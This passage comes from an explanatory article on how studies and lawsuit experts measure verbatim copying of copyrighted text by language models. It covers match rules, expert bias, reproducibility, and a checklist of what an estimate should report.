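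The match rule is also unpublished, although publishing it would reveal nothing about users. The publishers do state a match rule elsewhere in the same case. PPC Land reports that The Times and the Daily News group count an article as present in the defendants' data only if 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a sequence of 16 words. Before comparing the texts, they remove quotations and all non-letter characters. An outsider could apply that rule to another collection, but not the rule behind the 24 passages.

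Both sides in the lawsuits paid experts, which affects how the experiments were chosen as well as how the results were interpreted. OpenAI's expert asked about randomly chosen articles, most of them old and obscure, and found no copies. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Shawn Shan, the authors' expert, prompted the models about 5.3 million times with book passages hundreds of words long. Fewer than 1% of these attempts produced a 30-word match, but the longest copied passage, from *A Game of Thrones*, was 1,899 words long. Each expert may have reported his results correctly, but each chose a method likely to help the side that hired him. Opposing experts can correct each other, so a count that both sides accept deserves more trust than a number from a company's product page.

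Academic work has such ties too. Two of the six researchers behind the 8–15% estimate worked at Google DeepMind, and Google's Gemini models had the lowest rates in their study. Google and OpenAI also contributed credits towards the cost of running models. None of this is evidence of bias, and the results were unwelcome to every company whose models were tested. The difference is that other researchers can check the work for errors, because Aerni and colleagues released their code, prompts, model answers and matches. A critic who thinks 50 characters is too short can go through the matches and discard the stock phrases.

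Repeating the whole experiment is more difficult. Aerni and colleagues warn that the commercial services they used may change or disappear, and once a company withdraws a model version, researchers can no longer generate new answers from it. The saved answers remain available, but they don't show how the old model would have responded to a different prompt. The released data also doesn't include the 10-terabyte web collection. For copyright reasons, the team published only web addresses for the human-written texts, so parts of the human comparison will be lost as those pages disappear.

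Barmina and colleagues' results are the easiest to reproduce because their models, training corpora and code are all public. They also fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine which tokens the program draws. The main obstacle is the cost of building and storing the indexes. The most widely used chatbots have secret training data, so the studies that outsiders can check most thoroughly are limited to less widely used models.

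### What an estimate should report

- **Use:** where the prompts came from, what tasks they cover, and whether users asked for existing text.
- **System:** the exact model version, and whether web search and an output filter were active.
- **Searched text:** its size, dates and contents, and how much of it the model was trained on, if known.
- **Match rule:** the minimum length and permitted differences, with results for at least one shorter and one longer threshold.
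- **Counts:** the number of matches, responses, conversations and users, so that readers can calculate other rates.
- **Sampling error:** an interval based on independent units, such as users or articles.
- **Search error:** the share of planted copies found, the share of hits confirmed by hand, and an estimate of chance overlap.
- **Access and interests:** who paid, who chose the method, and which prompts, answers and matches others can inspect.
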